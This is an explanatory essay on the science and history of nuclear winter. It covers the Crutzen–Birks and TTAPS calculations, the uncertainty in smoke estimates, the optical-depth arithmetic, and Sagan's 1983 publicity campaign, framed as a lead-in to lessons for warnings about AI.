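# Nuclear winter: campaigning on a catastrophe known only from models, and its lessons for warnings about AI

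## What nuclear winter is and why it can only be modelled

Nuclear winter is a severe, lasting cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that could follow a nuclear war. Weapons exploding over cities and industrial areas would start very large fires, and some of the smoke would rise above the weather, where it would block sunlight for months or years. Crops would fail far outside the countries at war. Atmospheric scientists first estimated these effects in 1982 and 1983, late in the Cold War. They still disagree about how much smoke a war would send up, and therefore about how cold the surface would become. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so scientists have to study it through calculations and real events that resemble some part of it.

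### How burning cities could cool the Earth

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can set fire to buildings and vegetation over a wide area. How the fires develop depends on the amount, type and dampness of the fuel, the wind and the terrain, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of four decades of research. Broken gas lines feed fires, while rubble from collapsed buildings can smother them. Where fuel is dense, the ground flat and the wind light, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. The inward wind keeps the firestorm from spreading, but everything burnable inside it burns, and the column can carry smoke very high.

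Smoke is a mixture of tar, ash and soot. Soot, or black carbon, is the dark part, and it matters most here because it absorbs sunlight. Fires with open flames make smoke rich in soot, according to an assessment by SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems. A layer of sooty smoke high in the air absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so less sunlight reaches the ground. The layer lets through most of the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat, so the surface still cools at night but warms less by day. This is roughly the greenhouse effect in reverse. The interiors of continents would cool fastest because they have no ocean nearby to release stored heat.

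Colder and darker conditions also mean less rain. In *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) expect this combination to do the most harm to people by shortening growing seasons and causing harvests to fail. Researchers measure smoke injections in teragrams (1 Tg is a million metric tons). Robock and colleagues discuss cases ranging from 5 Tg, for a war between India and Pakistan, to 150 Tg, for one between the United States and Russia.

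Nuclear explosions also throw up dust and spread radioactive fallout, and scientists studied both long before they studied smoke. Dust in the stratosphere cools the surface too, but mineral dust mostly scatters sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. In the 1980s, scientists estimated that dust from a large war would lower the Northern Hemisphere's average temperature for the year by about one degree Celsius. Fallout kills people where it lands, and lethal doses might cover several per cent of the hemisphere. In a lecture summarised in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimated that the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, fallout a tenth as many, and environmental change together with the breakdown of society ten times as many as the explosions. Toon also calls deaths from blast and burns relatively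 easy to compute and deaths from environmental change difficult to predict, so the largest of the three figures is also the least certain.

How long smoke stays in the air and shades the ground depends mainly on its height. In the troposphere, the layer that holds the weather, rain washes smoke out within days or weeks. No rain falls in the stratosphere, the layer above, which begins at about 11 kilometres on average and higher in the tropics. Smoke that reaches it stays up for months to years and spreads around the globe, as Tarshish and Romps (2022) explain in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*. Sunlight warms soot, and the warmed air rises, so smoke that began near the top of the troposphere may climb into the stratosphere. Tarshish and Romps add that it is unclear how much smoke from surface fires would get that high.

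### What people have observed and what they must compute

An experiment on the whole chain would require burning many cities. Scouras and colleagues write that scientists instead break the problem into parts and study each part with theory, simulation and analogues, which are real events that resemble one link of the chain.

The nearest analogue is Hiroshima, the only nuclear firestorm on record. Researchers used to estimate the height of its smoke from photographs. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes another source, which a team led by the atmospheric scientist David Romps found in 2026. Ninety-seven minutes after the explosion, the navigator of the *Enola Gay*, which had dropped the bomb, wrote "CLOUD GONE" in the flight log. By then the aircraft was at least 750 kilometres away and about 7.4 kilometres up. A military memorandum recorded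 that haze, not the curvature of the Earth, had limited the crew's view, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon. Using this geometry and correcting for the way air bends light, Romps's team calculated with 95 per cent confidence that the smoke reached at least 11.3 kilometres. The result depends heavily on two words and one memorandum, and it covers only the smoke's height. How much soot the column carried remains unknown.

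Romps's team places the smoke well into the upper troposphere. Robock, Xia and colleagues go further in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023), writing that the firestorms at Hiroshima and in San Francisco after the 1906 earthquake pumped smoke into the stratosphere. The figure from the flight log is a minimum, so it neither contradicts nor establishes their claim. Neither fire caused a global winter, but the theory doesn't predict that a single burning city would. It concerns scores or hundreds of such fires within a few days.

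Volcanoes supply evidence for a different part of the chain, showing that a thin layer of particles in the stratosphere can change the weather over much of the world. Large eruptions put sulphur gas there, and it turns into fine droplets that linger for a few years and cool the surface. But the droplets reflect sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it and heats the surrounding air, so an eruption is a poor guide to how smoke would rise and spread. More recently, scientists have found that wildfires can also put smoke into the stratosphere, as WebWire's *Chasing Fire Clouds in Utah* recounts.

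None of these events gives the quantity that decides the outcome, which is a product of several others:

*soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per ton of fuel burned × share of the soot that gets that high*

If each of the five factors were wrong by, say, a factor of two, and all in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 32. The area burned depends on who fights, with how many weapons and against which targets, which physics cannot predict. Robock, Xia and Mian argue that the danger is real and that governments ignore it, but they also identify the behaviour of fuel and fire in an attacked city as a key unknown. Climate modellers can be more confident about the later steps, because several groups have calculated similar cooling from the same amount of soot at the same height.

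### From ozone to smoke

Officials suspected early that a large nuclear war might do more than destroy its targets. In 1958 Robert Cutler, President Dwight Eisenhower's special assistant for national security affairs, reported on a war exercise in a memo that Robock and colleagues quote. He called the effect of such a war "quite incalculable" and wrote that nobody knew what it would do to the weather or crop cycles. Over the next two decades scientists worked mostly on fallout, dust and, from the early 1970s, the ozone layer, the part of the stratosphere that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

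Research on how supersonic airliners and nuclear explosions might damage the ozone layer led to the work on smoke. John Birks, one of the two chemists who made the first smoke calculation, retold this history in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2026. Had airlines bought fleets of supersonic aircraft, the planes would have flown in the lower stratosphere and released nitrogen oxides there. The Dutch scientist Paul Crutzen had shown that these gases destroy ozone. A nuclear fireball also makes them, by heating air until its nitrogen and oxygen combine. In 1973, according to a later review by the US National Academies, Foley and Ruderman pointed out that megaton-size explosions would carry the gases up into the ozone layer (a megaton, or Mt, is an explosive yield equal to one million tons of TNT). Ozone loss was the "major issue", according to the SCOPE assessment, when the US National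 Academy of Sciences reported on the long-term effects of nuclear war in 1975. A few authors had mentioned smoke in passing in the 1960s, but none had quantified its effect.

In autumn 1981 *Ambio*, an environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, invited Crutzen to write for a special issue on nuclear war. Fishman, Birks and colleagues (2023), in *A Tribute to Paul Crutzen (1933–2021)*, trace the project to the tension over nuclear missiles in Eastern and Western Europe. In 1982 the United States and the Soviet Union held more than 50,000 warheads between them. Both relied on deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. Each also feared a first strike, an attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces before it could use them. New missiles increased that fear. The American Pershing II, which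 NATO planned to station in West Germany from late 1983, could reach its targets within minutes. President Ronald Reagan, in office since January 1981, was spending heavily on missiles, bombers and submarines. Opposition also grew, and the nuclear freeze movement called on both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It drew perhaps a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, and in May 1983 the US House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution.

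Crutzen, then at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, asked Birks to join him. They meant only to update the ozone estimates. Birks calculated how much nitric oxide the explosions in *Ambio*'s scenario would make and at what heights. Crutzen put the figures into a computer model of the atmosphere, which produced no ozone loss. The scenario assumed modern weapons, most of them under one megaton, and fireballs from explosions that small do not reach the stratosphere. When the two added some larger explosions, the model produced the expected loss, at about 50 per cent in the Northern Hemisphere.

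Lower in the atmosphere, nitrogen oxides help to form ozone, an ingredient of smog, instead of destroying it. So Crutzen and Birks asked whether a nuclear war would fill the air with toxic smog. Fires would supply more of the necessary gases, and Crutzen had already studied the burning of vegetation in Brazil. But smog also needs sunlight, and the literature on forest fires emphasised how much smoke they produce. The pair therefore calculated how much light would get through the smoke, expecting to use the result to correct their smog calculation. Fishman and colleagues, including Birks, report the result as a loss of up to 99 per cent of the sunlight at the ground.

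Crutzen and Birks published "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon" in *Ambio* in June 1982 (reprinted in Crutzen and Brauch, 2016, *Paul J. Crutzen*). Their central calculation is short enough to follow by hand. They assumed that a 5,750 Mt war would burn one million square kilometres of forest, about the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together. They estimated 400 million tons of smoke from the weight of the vegetation, assuming that a quarter of it would burn, and 200 million tons by scaling up the smoke from a normal year of American forest fires. About a quarter of the smoke would be soot.

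Not all of the smoke would be in the air at once. They supposed that the fires would last two months and that rain would remove an average particle after 5 to 10 days, so between a twelfth and a sixth of the total would be aloft at any time. Spread over half of the Northern Hemisphere, that comes to between 0.1 and 0.5 grams of smoke above each square metre. Each gram blocks light as a surface of 4 to 9 square metres would. Multiplying the two figures gives the optical depth, a measure of how much a layer of smoke weakens the light passing through it, and the light that gets through shrinks exponentially:

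*light at the ground = light above the smoke × e^(−optical depth)*

If there are 0.5 grams of smoke above each square metre of ground, and each gram blocks 9 square metres of light, the optical depth is 4.5. This cuts the light of an overhead sun about ninetyfold, and the light of a lower sun by more. Crutzen and Birks calculated that noon sunlight in summer would fall by a factor of between 2 and 150.

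Only the mild end of that enormous range had a precedent. In September 1950, smoke from more than 100 Canadian forest fires halved the sunlight measured in Washington. The 99 per cent figure describes the severe end. The two chemists assumed a round number for the burned area, which they called a working hypothesis and thought too low. They defended it by noting that it was 4 per cent of the temperate and northern forests and only about 20 times what wildfires burn in a year. A smaller area would have thinned the smoke in proportion.

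Crutzen and Birks made two omissions that mattered more for later work. They left out the smoke from burning cities, which they thought might be "enormously important", because they lacked the data to estimate it, and they did not calculate surface temperatures. They described smoke particles as strong absorbers of infrared radiation as well as sunlight. Such smoke would trap some of the ground's heat while blocking sunlight, and Robock and colleagues point out that Crutzen and Birks did not say whether the net effect would be cooling or warming. Richard Turco, Toon and three colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, addressed both omissions the following year.

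## From warheads to temperatures: the 1983 calculation

Before turning to nuclear war, the five members of TTAPS had studied dust from volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and Martian storms, and they already had computer models of how airborne particles change a planet's temperature. In an early check on these models, the group calculated how much the Earth should cool after a major volcanic eruption. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, reported in the magazine *Parade* that the answers, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements (Sagan 1983). That check covered only a small part of the nuclear war calculation, which involved dark smoke and a cooling of tens of degrees.

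*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) linked a war scenario to two physical models. The scenario supplied the quantities of dust and smoke at various heights. A particle model tracked the particles as they clumped together, sank and washed out of the air, and a climate model calculated temperatures in a single column of air. Each step took the previous step's output as given, so errors in one step carried into the next.

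### The war and its fires

The baseline scenario was a war of 10,400 explosions, each between 0.1 and 10 Mt, with a total yield of 5,000 Mt. That was a little under two-fifths of the combined American and Soviet arsenals, as Sagan (1983) counted them in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*. About 57 per cent of the yield went off at the surface, against hardened targets such as missile silos, and threw up dust. A fifth struck urban and industrial targets from the air. Sagan defended the size of the war by arguing that a small nuclear war would be almost impossible to contain.

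In *Nuclear winter*, a study of how science and politics mixed in the debate, Martin (1988) objected that the paper gave no detailed strategic reason for any of its scenarios. Martin also relayed the climate modeller Michael MacCracken's account of how the group chose its baseline. A draft had used a war of 10,000 Mt. After receiving comments, the group corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke and halved the size of the war. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted climate stayed the same. The smaller war was arguably more realistic, but the episode shows how freely the group could change the first input to its calculation.

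The smoke estimate is a product of five factors, like the earlier one for soot in the stratosphere, but it covers all the smoke at every height:

*smoke = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × smoke per ton of fuel burned × share of the smoke left after rain*

Fuel here means everything on the ground that can burn, from trees to furniture. The fourth factor is the fraction of the burned mass that leaves the fire as fine particles, usually a few per cent. The fifth allows for "black rain", which can form in the cloud over a large fire and wash out some of the smoke immediately, as happened at Hiroshima.

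Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter* (1985), a review for *Physics Today*, set out the baseline values for three kinds of land:

| | Forests | Inner cities | Outer cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel (kg per m²) | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Share that burns | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Smoke per ton burned | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share left after rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
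| Smoke (Tg) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

In the outer cities, an area of 228,000 square kilometres with 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre holds about 6,840 Tg of fuel. Half of it burns, 4.5 per cent of that becomes fine smoke, and three-quarters of the smoke remains after rain, which leaves 115 Tg. The three columns add up to 210 Tg, and long-smouldering fires brought the TTAPS total to 225 Tg. The inner cities have by far the most fuel per square metre but contribute little, because they are small and because the group assumed that firestorms there would emit less smoke and lose half of it to rain.

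None of these values came from measurements of a burning modern city. Even the area that one bomb would burn is hard to estimate. SCOPE's *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust* reports nearly complete burnout at Hiroshima wherever the bomb's heat exceeded 7 calories per square centimetre, but at Nagasaki only above 20. Because the heat reaching each square centimetre falls with the square of the distance, the lower threshold implies almost three times the burned area for the same bomb, ignoring haze and hills.

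Levi and Rothman concentrated on the cities. To burn 240,000 square kilometres of them, the attackers would have to space 1,000 Mt evenly over virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries. Levi and Rothman treated this as an upper limit and very improbable, since it would probably require both alliances to set out to burn nearly all of each other's cities. Real target lists overlap, so some warheads would hit districts that were already burning and add little smoke. Moscow alone might be hit by 60 warheads. Allowing for this overlap could cut the burned area to a quarter of that figure.

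Researchers estimated the amount of fuel in cities from a few surveys of American buildings and assumptions about how tall and close together buildings were. They took the figures for smoke per ton of fuel from laboratory fires and deliberate forest burns. They had little evidence for how much of the smoke rain would wash out.

The estimate of forest smoke was the easiest part to revise. Small and Bush compiled the locations of rural military sites and the vegetation and weather around them. Their *Smoke production from multiple nuclear explosions in nonurban areas* (1985) estimated substantially less wildland smoke than earlier studies had. Levi and Rothman cite Small and Bush's upper limit as 70,000 square kilometres of forest burned, a seventh of the TTAPS figure. That change alone would cut the baseline smoke total from 210 Tg to about 140 Tg.

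The last assumption about the smoke was its height. TTAPS put about 5 per cent of it in the stratosphere and the rest below, where rain could wash it out. Levi and Rothman give typical heights of 1 to 7 kilometres for smoke from city fires, though firestorms could send it much higher. The smoke column over Hamburg, which Allied bombers burned in 1943, reached an estimated 13 kilometres. Only about 5 per cent of the fire-bomb raids of the Second World War started firestorms.

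### From smoke to sunlight

In symbols, the light equation that Crutzen and Birks used is:

*I = I₀ × e^(−τ)*

Here *I₀* is the sunlight above the smoke, *I* is the sunlight below it, and *τ* is the optical depth:

*τ = (mass of smoke ÷ area it covers) × absorption per gram*

For pure soot, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, used 6.21 square metres per gram.

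If 150 Tg of soot spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere's 255 million square kilometres, there would be 0.59 grams above each square metre. Multiplying that by 6.21 gives an optical depth of 3.65, so only 2.6 per cent of the light from an overhead sun would get through (e^(−3.65) ≈ 0.026). With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, light would travel twice as far through the smoke, doubling the exponent, and less than 0.1 per cent would get through.

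If 5 Tg of soot were spread over the whole globe, 510 million square kilometres, each square metre would have about 0.01 grams above it. The optical depth would be 0.061, and 94 per cent of overhead sunlight would get through. In the climate model that Robock and colleagues ran with 5 Tg, the global average loss of sunlight at the ground peaked at 15 watts per square metre, nearly a tenth of what the ground normally absorbs. This is somewhat more than the 6 per cent loss in the hand calculation, as one would expect because most sunlight arrives at a slant.

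TTAPS used a lower absorption because most smoke isn't soot. The share of pure carbon in smoke runs from about 10 per cent for burning vegetation to about 80 per cent for oil and gas. Levi and Rothman give the group's value as 2 square metres per gram, at the bottom of their own range of 2 to 5. At that value, 150 Tg of smoke over the hemisphere lets through 31 per cent of overhead sunlight, twelve times as much as 150 Tg of soot, so it matters when comparing studies whether they count smoke or soot.

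For the baseline of 210 Tg, the equation gives an optical depth of 1.65. Smoke that thick lets through 19 per cent of the light from an overhead sun, or about 4 per cent when the sun is 30 degrees up. The smoke and the dust above it also scatter some light back to space. In the abstract of *Nuclear winter*, average light falls to a few per cent of normal after many simulated wars of several thousand megatons. Sagan compared this to the light under a dense overcast and noted that many plants can barely make enough food to survive in such light.

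### How errors multiply

Errors in the factors multiply, and the light then changes exponentially with the smoke. Starting from the baseline and using the TTAPS absorption value, the two effects combine like this:

| Change to the baseline | Smoke (Tg) | Optical depth | Overhead sunlight reaching the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three factors halved | 26 | 0.21 | 81% |
| Two factors halved | 53 | 0.41 | 66% |
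| One factor halved | 105 | 0.82 | 44% |
| No change | 210 | 1.65 | 19% |
| One factor doubled | 420 | 3.3 | 4% |
| Two factors doubled | 840 | 6.6 | 0.1% |

Overestimates affect the result more than underestimates. The baseline already blocks four-fifths of the light, so extra smoke can remove only the remaining fifth, but if the calculation contains three modest overestimates, the dim twilight it predicts would be an ordinary hazy day. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) likewise notes that the effect of thick smoke may level off above a certain optical depth.

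The errors need not all point the same way. If each of the five factors is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, some cancel, and the typical error in the smoke estimate is closer to a factor of five than 32. But the errors may not be independent, because a group that leaned towards the worst case at each step, or towards the mildest, would push all five factors in one direction.

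To put numbers on this, Levi and Rothman allowed the burned area, the burned fuel per square metre and the smoke per ton in outer cities to vary fourfold each, and the share left after rain to vary twofold. Multiplying the four lowest values gives about 3 Tg of smoke, and the four highest give 365 Tg. Such extremes are unlikely to coincide, so they treated every value within a range as equally probable and calculated the spread of the product. Their range for the whole war, two standard deviations wide, ran from 4 to 318 Tg. With the TTAPS absorption value, 4 Tg would dim the overhead sun by about 3 per cent and 318 Tg by about 92 per cent. The TTAPS estimate lies in the upper half of the range.

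### From sunlight to temperature

TTAPS calculated temperatures with a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air divided into layers. For each layer, the program adds up the sunlight absorbed and the infrared radiation gained and lost, then adjusts the temperature. If the air below becomes too much warmer than the air above it, the program mixes the two, as rising warm air does in nature. Smoke moves the heating from the ground to the upper layers. The ground keeps losing heat, and because cold air doesn't rise, the air near the ground mixes little with the warm air above.

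The height of the smoke therefore affects how cold the surface gets, as well as how long it stays cold. Levi and Rothman illustrate this with a deliberately crude model of the Earth whose surface starts at 30 °C. A smoke layer that blocks all sunlight cools the surface to −39 °C if it lies above the greenhouse gases, but only to 9 °C if it lies below them, because the gases then send some of the heat from the smoke back down. In a more careful one-dimensional study they cite, the surface cooled by 32 °C with smoke spread evenly up to 10 kilometres, and by 22 °C with most of the smoke near the ground. A thin, low layer might even warm the surface slightly.

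Levi and Rothman report that in the baseline case, land temperatures fell by about 30 °C in the first 20 days and were still below normal after a year. The abstract of *Nuclear winter* gives minimum land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C for many of the large wars. Sagan compared such figures with the last ice age, when temperatures fell by about 10 °C, though over a far longer period.

Smoke caused most of this cooling in the model, but dust prolonged it. The fireballs lifted much of the dust into the stratosphere. When the group simulated a war with dust but no smoke, temperatures fell by at most 7 °C but were still several degrees below normal after 300 days. When it simulated a war with smoke but no dust, temperatures recovered sooner.

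### Why a war of 100 megatons came out nearly as cold

Another of the group's scenarios used only 100 Mt, a fiftieth of the baseline yield, but land temperatures fell about as sharply and stayed below freezing for months. Sagan called this perhaps the most striking and unexpected result of the study.

Total yield is a misleading measure of the 100 Mt war, because all of it fell on cities, in 1,000 explosions of 0.1 Mt each. The baseline war used only 1,000 of its 5,000 Mt on urban and industrial targets, so the smaller war delivered a tenth of the baseline's attack on cities with a fiftieth of its total yield. All its warheads also hit inner cities, where fuel was densest. Levi and Rothman estimated that the fires would cover about a tenth of the urban area of some 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. Martin notes that readers often took the scenario to mean 100 bombs on 100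 cities. Sagan's article may have contributed to this misreading, since it describes the centres of 100 major cities burning. Martin doubted that any militarily realistic use of 100 Mt would burn so many city centres or cool the climate much.

Targeting explains only part of the result. According to Levi and Rothman, the group also changed its assumptions. It doubled both the fuel per square metre in city centres and the share of each city that counted as centre, and it more than doubled the share of burned fuel that became lasting smoke. Together these changes raised the smoke almost tenfold, to roughly 130 Tg, or about 60 per cent of the baseline amount. With the baseline assumptions, the same attack on city centres would have produced about 14 Tg, which by the light equation would block only about a tenth of overhead sunlight.

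Sagan describes the inputs differently. He keeps the baseline figure of 10 grams of burned fuel per square centimetre and raises only the share that becomes lasting smoke, from 1.1 to 3.3 per cent. On those numbers, producing 130 Tg of smoke would mean burning nearly 40,000 square kilometres of city centre, more than three times the baseline's area. By either account, the small war differed from the large one in much more than size.

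The remaining difference in smoke had little effect on the minimum temperature, because both amounts blocked nearly all the light once the model counted scattering and slanting sunlight. Sagan put average light at a few per cent of normal in both cases. He also assumed that the small war's smoke would rise high into the atmosphere, where it cools the surface more. After the small war, which raised no dust, temperatures returned to within a degree of normal within the 300 days that the group simulated, but they did not after the baseline war.

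Sagan inferred from these cases a very rough threshold for severe effects, at about 100 Tg of smoke injected more or less at once. In the light equation, overhead sunlight falls smoothly as smoke increases, from 68 per cent at 50 Tg to 46 per cent at 100 Tg and 31 per cent at 150 Tg, so a sharp threshold would have to come from another part of the model.

### What the model left out

The single column had no ocean beneath it. In a 2023 account of the field's history, Robock and colleagues explain that its surface stored no heat because TTAPS meant it to represent the middle of a continent. Without the heat that an ocean releases, the result was too cold. TTAPS estimated the error by running the model again with an ocean surface. As Levi and Rothman report, the fall in temperature should be about 30 per cent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 per cent smaller on coasts, so a drop of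 30 °C becomes 21 °C inland and 9 °C by the sea.

The model also had no winds. TTAPS assumed that the smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere at once, whereas real smoke would start as separate clouds, which block less light on average. If the baseline smoke covered only half the hemisphere at double thickness, about 52 per cent of overhead sunlight would reach the ground on average, instead of 19 per cent. Winds would also carry some smoke to places where rain would remove it faster. Leaving out winds therefore exaggerated the early cooling in the north. Winds could also bring smoke and cold to the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere, which a single-column model cannot show.

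The model also simplified by using sunlight averaged over the year. It probably understated the cooling from a summer war, when there is more sunlight to lose, and overstated the cooling from a winter war. This matters for food because crops grow mainly in summer.

Several feedbacks would have made the winter longer. In the model, rain washed smoke out of the whole troposphere at normal rates, but Sagan pointed out that the upper troposphere might be very dry. He added that warm smoke over cold ground would hold the air still and slow the removal of particles. TTAPS also fixed the vertical extent of the smoke. Robock, Oman and colleagues count this as an artificial limit on the smoke's lifetime, because it left out the rise of sun-warmed soot. One feedback reduces the cooling, because particles absorb more infrared radiation as they clump together and so trap more of the ground's heat.

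The model probably overstated how cold continents would become and understated how long smoke would last if it rose high enough. Researchers soon began to test both points with three-dimensional models. None of these corrections changes the estimate of how much smoke there would be, which was the most uncertain part of the calculation.

The group printed many of these reservations. Turco and colleagues called their results "necessarily imprecise" because of the range of possible wars and the uncertainty in physical parameters, and they discussed the moderating effect of the oceans. Sagan wrote that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications" of what a war would do. He also said that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, from 40 °C to 30 °C, but he left this correction out of his later discussion to provide "a small margin of safety". Leaving such a margin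 is sensible when deciding what risks to avoid, though it makes the forecast less accurate. He also left out the longer life of the smoke, which would have made the predicted effects worse.

The paper's qualifications were easy to miss. Martin observes that most readers and commentators relied on the abstract and tables, which highlighted the extreme temperatures over land, and missed what the text said about oceans. NASA's catalogue entry for the paper states that 100 Mt would be enough to bring months of freezing temperatures to a Northern Hemisphere summer, but omits the condition that all 100 Mt would have to fall on cities.

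## How the scientists announced it and what policy they drew from it

Most people who heard of nuclear winter in 1983 learned of it from a Sunday newspaper supplement or the news coverage that followed. The supplement came out almost eight weeks before the calculation appeared in a journal. Scientists had already reviewed the results in private, and a public relations agency had spent months preparing the announcement. Sagan soon used the finding to call on the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their nuclear arsenals by more than 90 per cent.

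### From a closed meeting to the Sunday papers

Almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983 to examine the TTAPS results, according to Sagan. That month 40 biologists assessed what the predicted cold, darkness and radiation would do to plants, animals and people. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, included the biologists' conclusions in a second paper.

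Also in April, the organisers of a public conference hired the agency Porter & Novelli. The details come from *Nuclear Winter* (*Reason* magazine, 1985), an article hostile to the campaign, which cites an interview with the agency's chairman, Jack Porter. The agency sought coverage in outlets including *Parade* and Phil Donahue's television talk show, and the campaign cost $100,000. In the week before the launch, a bomb destroyed the US Marines' quarters in Beirut and American troops invaded Grenada. Porter at first saw both events as competition, but restrictions on covering the invasion left reporters short of news, which he thought helped the conference.

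The campaign relied heavily on Sagan's fame. He had presented the hugely popular television science series *Cosmos* and won a Pulitzer Prize. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, he wasn't a major scientific contributor to the TTAPS paper, but the group needed his public standing because it expected controversy. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director, Clarence Syvertson, feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded Syvertson to drop his objections.

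*Parade* published Sagan's article on 30 October. The cover showed a globe half in shadow with the question "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" Martin gives the supplement's circulation as 30 million, while according to Smithsonian magazine more than 10 million Americans received it. Both figures are for distribution, and the number of people who read the article is unknown.

The conference opened in Washington the next day and ran until 1 November. More than 200 scientists took part, according to the publisher of its proceedings, *The Cold and the Dark* (Ehrlich, Sagan and colleagues, 1985). Sagan and Ehrlich summarised the findings on the first day, and panels discussed the details on the second. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who attended, wrote in *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'* that there were "very few empty chairs and very many television cameras". He also noticed that many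 people didn't return for the second day's panels.

A satellite link let scientists in Moscow join the discussion. The climate scientist Alan Robock, who attended, recalls in Science Friday's *40 Years Of Sounding The Alarm On Nuclear Winter* (2023) that two Soviet researchers, Alexandrov and Stenchikov, had done a similar calculation and found the same cold and darkness. Their three-dimensional simulation, which Sagan called "still very crude", showed temperatures 15 to more than 40 °C lower over much of the globe forty days after the war. The result supported the claim that smoke would cool the climate, but it couldn't show that a war would produce that much smoke.

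*Science* published the climate and biology papers on 23 December. Sagan's policy article, "Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe", appeared in the winter 1983/84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, a quarterly that many officials and strategists read. The article lists both *Science* papers as "in press", so he had drawn his policy conclusions before other scientists could read the published evidence.

### Publicity before publication

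Sagan considered nuclear war the greatest threat to humanity, but some Reagan administration officials thought it could be won or at least survived. According to Smithsonian magazine, Sagan went public because he believed science alone would not convince them. In *Parade*, he also cited the April review, telling readers that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised the results and that only "points of detail" remained in dispute.

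These are good reasons for a public campaign, but weaker ones for starting it before publication. Waiting eight weeks would hardly have changed the risk of war, and it would have let outside scientists check the calculation before journalists asked them about it. *Reason* called a publicity campaign launched ahead of the study "very unusual" and claimed, without offering a survey as support, that most scientists considered such arrangements destructive of honest inquiry.

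Private review improved the work by catching the error in the density of the smoke. But readers of *Parade* could not see how much the result for a 100 Mt war depended on the group's altered assumptions about fuel and smoke. Sagan told them that the war consisted "only in low-yield airbursts over cities" and that the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low". *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986) reports that he elsewhere described a 100 Mt exchange as "a pure tactical war, in Europe, say". A tactical war, fought mainly against military forces, would be very different from the group's 100 Mt scenario of 1,000 explosions over city centres.

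Readers also had to take some of the endorsements on trust. Sagan reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a National Academy of Sciences panel "has come to similar conclusions", but the Academy's research council did not issue its report until December 1984.

Sagan stated caveats in the popular versions. He wrote in *Parade* that nobody could test a nuclear war by experiment and that the group might have left out something important that would make the effects "more modest than we calculate". He immediately added that further harmful effects were possible, "even likely", because earlier researchers had underestimated fallout and overlooked the damage to the ozone layer. The same month, in a remark quoted by The World (2016), he said, "Maybe we've all made some serious mistake in the calculations", but added that he would not want to bet his life on it.

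The article left out the caveats that would have helped readers judge the numbers. Sagan gave a land temperature of −25 °C, the bottom of the range in the TTAPS abstract. He acknowledged that winds would thin the smoke over the Northern Hemisphere, but didn't include the estimate he gave in *Foreign Affairs* of how much this would reduce the cooling. Martin observes that some of the researchers worked harder at promoting the finding than at correcting exaggerations in the press.

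### Four versions of the danger to humanity

The authors described the threat to human survival differently in each publication:

| Publication | Danger to humanity | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| *Parade*, 30 October | "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species" | The effects might be milder than calculated |
| *Science*, climate paper, 23 December | "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species" | The results are "necessarily imprecise" |
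| *Science*, biology paper, 23 December | extinction "cannot be excluded" | The abstract gives extinction only as a possibility |
| *Foreign Affairs*, winter 1983/84 | "a real danger of the extinction of humanity" | "We do not and cannot know that the worst would happen" |

The claim about human extinction came from the biologists and does not appear in the climate paper's abstract. Ehrlich, Harwell, Raven and colleagues (1983) wrote in *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below and that extinction could not be excluded. They presented these conclusions as the consensus of the biologists' meeting. "Cannot be excluded" literally means only that nobody has ruled extinction out. In his own articles, Sagan used the phrases "real possibility" and "real danger", which suggest a risk large enough to act on, but none of these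 passages gives a probability.

Later writers did not keep the two papers' claims separate. Smithsonian magazine, for example, joins the TTAPS climate paper's sentence about a threat to survivors to the biologists' sentence about extinction, and attributes both to TTAPS.

The biologists based their assessment on a far more severe case than the TTAPS baseline, a 10,000 Mt war in which 16,160 explosions used up three-quarters of the world's arsenals. TTAPS had also chosen unfavourable values for the uncertain physical quantities in this case. Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about 0.1 per cent of normal, too dark for photosynthesis. Ehrlich and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that decision-makers should know about the wars most likely to have long-term effects. This is a reasonable way to explore the worst that could happen, but we can learn little from it about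 what would probably happen.

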